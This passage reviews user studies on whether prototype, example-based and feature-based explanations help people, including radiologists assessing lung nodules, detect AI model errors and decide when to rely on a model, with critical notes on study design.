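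Kim and colleagues also asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the model with explanations. On average, it needed to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkouts, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Many prototype networks lose less accuracy than this compared with ordinary networks. But people may overestimate how much the explanations help them. If they want explanations for dangerous uses because they expect to catch mistakes, the results above suggest that they will often miss them. After seeing their scores, participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

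### Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

In practice, people often have an opinion of their own and must decide whether to follow the model or overrule it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared feature-based and example-based explanations for such decisions, using both tables and text. They identified three kinds of intuition that lead people to overrule a model:

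- They are confident of a different answer.
- They disagree with how the model used the features.
- They see signs that the model is unreliable for this kind of case.

Examples helped people rely on the model more appropriately, partly because they interfered less with people's own judgement. Feature weights require people to judge how much each feature should count, which is hard to do precisely. Some participants gave a wrong answer even though the model and their own first impression had both been right. For example, a doctor might correctly think a patient is ill and see that the model agrees, but then change the diagnosis to healthy after noticing that the model gave marker B a surprisingly low weight.

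Examples also made it easier to tell when the model might be wrong. Participants could see whether it had classified the examples correctly, and if it had got both wrong, they had a strong reason to doubt its new prediction. Feature-based explanations seldom gave such a clear signal, and they led to higher accuracy in only one scenario. In that scenario, the participants who correctly relied on the model either found nothing to object to in the explanation or had no strong opinion about the answer.

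The model gave its advice in both conditions, so the difference between them comes from the explanations. The warning signal comes from showing the model's past errors rather than from using examples. A typical prototype explanation lacks this signal because it shows a reference case for the predicted class but not how the model performs on similar cases. Designers could add this information to a prototype explanation or to a list of weights. The results are therefore stronger evidence for showing a model's record on similar cases than for using prototypes.

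#### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, which researchers use in place of the decision they care about. Proxy tasks are cheaper and easier to control, but they change how people use an explanation. Someone predicting the model's output must study the explanation because it is the best information available, while someone making a diagnosis can ignore it or accept the model's answer simply because an explanation is there.

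Buçinca and colleagues warned in the title of a 2020 paper that proxy tasks and subjective measures can mislead (cited in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane, 2025). For example, Davoodi and colleagues' workers could guess ProtoPNet's decision 96% of the time, but Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 54% of its wrong predictions. Knowing what a model will decide helps an auditor check its behaviour, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether the decision is correct.

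### Do combinations of examples and features work better?

Examples and feature weights show different things, but combining them has produced only modest results so far. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the combination of four methods did not clearly improve on prototypes or LIME alone, perhaps because it gave students too much to read.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, combined examples and highlighting in a simpler way. They explained an ordinary network's prediction by showing a similar training image. In some cases they also drew boxes around the part of the photograph that most influenced the prediction and the matching part of the training image. On a five-point scale, 163 participants rated whether the network's labels were correct. The network had mislabelled 24 of the 32 photographs, and each participant saw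 half of the mislabelled ones with boxes and half without.

The boxes made little difference. Kenny and colleagues report a significant difference between average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77, but these ratings are for two different sets of photographs, both with boxes, so they don't show that the boxes had any effect. The researchers then looked separately at the photographs whose labels people found plausible, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets, the boxes raised the average rating of such photographs from 2.83 to 3.04. The increase was significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the boxes can't lower the rating, and the researchers chose these photographs after seeing the results.

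Kenny and colleagues consider the higher rating appropriate, because a user who sees the box around the lemon can understand the label. But the same effect could make other errors seem more acceptable. All participants saw the label and an example, so the study measures the effect of adding boxes but not of showing an example.

#### Typical examples instead of the most similar ones

Ford and Keane instead used features to choose which examples to show. In a 2025 experiment, 98 English speakers checked a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was probably unfamiliar to them. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Every reading came with three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw the images most similar to the image being read, according to the network's internal features, and the other saw images typical of the predicted digit.

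To find typical images, Ford and Keane built a prototype for each digit by taking the median brightness of every pixel across that digit's training images. They then used LIME and a related method, SAGE, to find the regions that mattered most to the network, and chose the three training images that were most similar to the prototype in those regions.

| | Most similar images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
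| Average rating of wrong readings (1 = wrong, 5 = right) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right readings | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Readings judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Readings judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per reading | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical images helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct readings. The five-point gain is about two more correct judgements out of 36. A likely reason is that when the network misreads a 4 as a 7, the most similar 7s are badly written ones that look like a 4. These make the mistake seem plausible, while typical 7s make it obvious. The result is encouraging for prototype models, provided that training keeps their prototypes typical.

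However, the more useful explanation was also the less faithful one. The most similar images show which cases the network's internal features place near the new one. The score for typical images compares training images with the prototype, not with the new image. If the method ranks all the training images of the predicted digit, as Ford and Keane describe, every image the network classifies as a 7 gets the same three examples. These show what a 7 should look like, which helps people check the answer, but not why the network gave it.

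The two groups did not differ significantly in trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Both found explanations less helpful when the network's reading was wrong. Both groups also saw that reading, so the differences between them come from the choice of examples. No third group saw only the reading, so the study doesn't measure how much better examples are than no explanation.

### What happens when experts use prototypes?

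Most of these participants knew little about the subject of the predictions. Experts might benefit more, because they can judge whether a similarity is medically relevant. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) studied six radiologists at the University Hospital of Ulm, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. They rated how likely lung nodules (small growths) were to be malignant on a scale from 1 to 5.

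A deep prototype network called Proto-Caps assisted them. Unlike ProtoPNet, it learns from labels for features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge looks. It scores each feature and finds a prototype for it, then combines the prototypes' internal features to predict malignancy. For example, a radiologist might see that the model scored a nodule's edge 4 out of 5 for sharpness, along with a picture of a typical nodule with a similar edge.

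Each radiologist assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the model's prediction for 12 of the nodules. For another 12, they also saw the attribute scores, and for the last 12, they saw both the scores and the prototypes. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each group.

When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with the full explanation, while the scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the explanations became longer. The prototypes thus seem to have made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right.

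Other kinds of explanation carry this danger too. Gallée and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which highlighted keywords and written justifications improved people's decisions when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The lung study can't show whether prototypes are more or less misleading than weights, because its attribute scores describe the nodule and are not weights on its features.

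Five of the six radiologists said that the scores had helped them judge malignancy, but only three said the same of the prototypes, even though the prototypes seem to have influenced their decisions more. Some regarded the model as a second opinion, and one said that the examples could draw attention to parts of the image that a radiologist had overlooked.

One group of nodules came with the prediction alone, which partly separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. But the three groups contained different nodules, so one group may have been harder to judge. The model was wrong about only six nodules in each group, so a single unusually difficult one that all six radiologists misjudged would lower their average accuracy on those six by 17 percentage points. The radiologists also never worked without the model, so the study can't show whether its advice helped them.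 They saw flat images, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which may have made them more willing to follow the model.

The study also showed the radiologists far more model errors than they would see in practice. Gallée and colleagues report an accuracy of 93% for Proto-Caps, so it is right about 13 times as often as it is wrong. If the prototypes raised the radiologists' accuracy by one point when the model was right, they would be worth showing unless they lowered it by more than about 13 points when the model was wrong. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. It also assumes that the model stays as accurate on new patients, which a hospital would need to check first.
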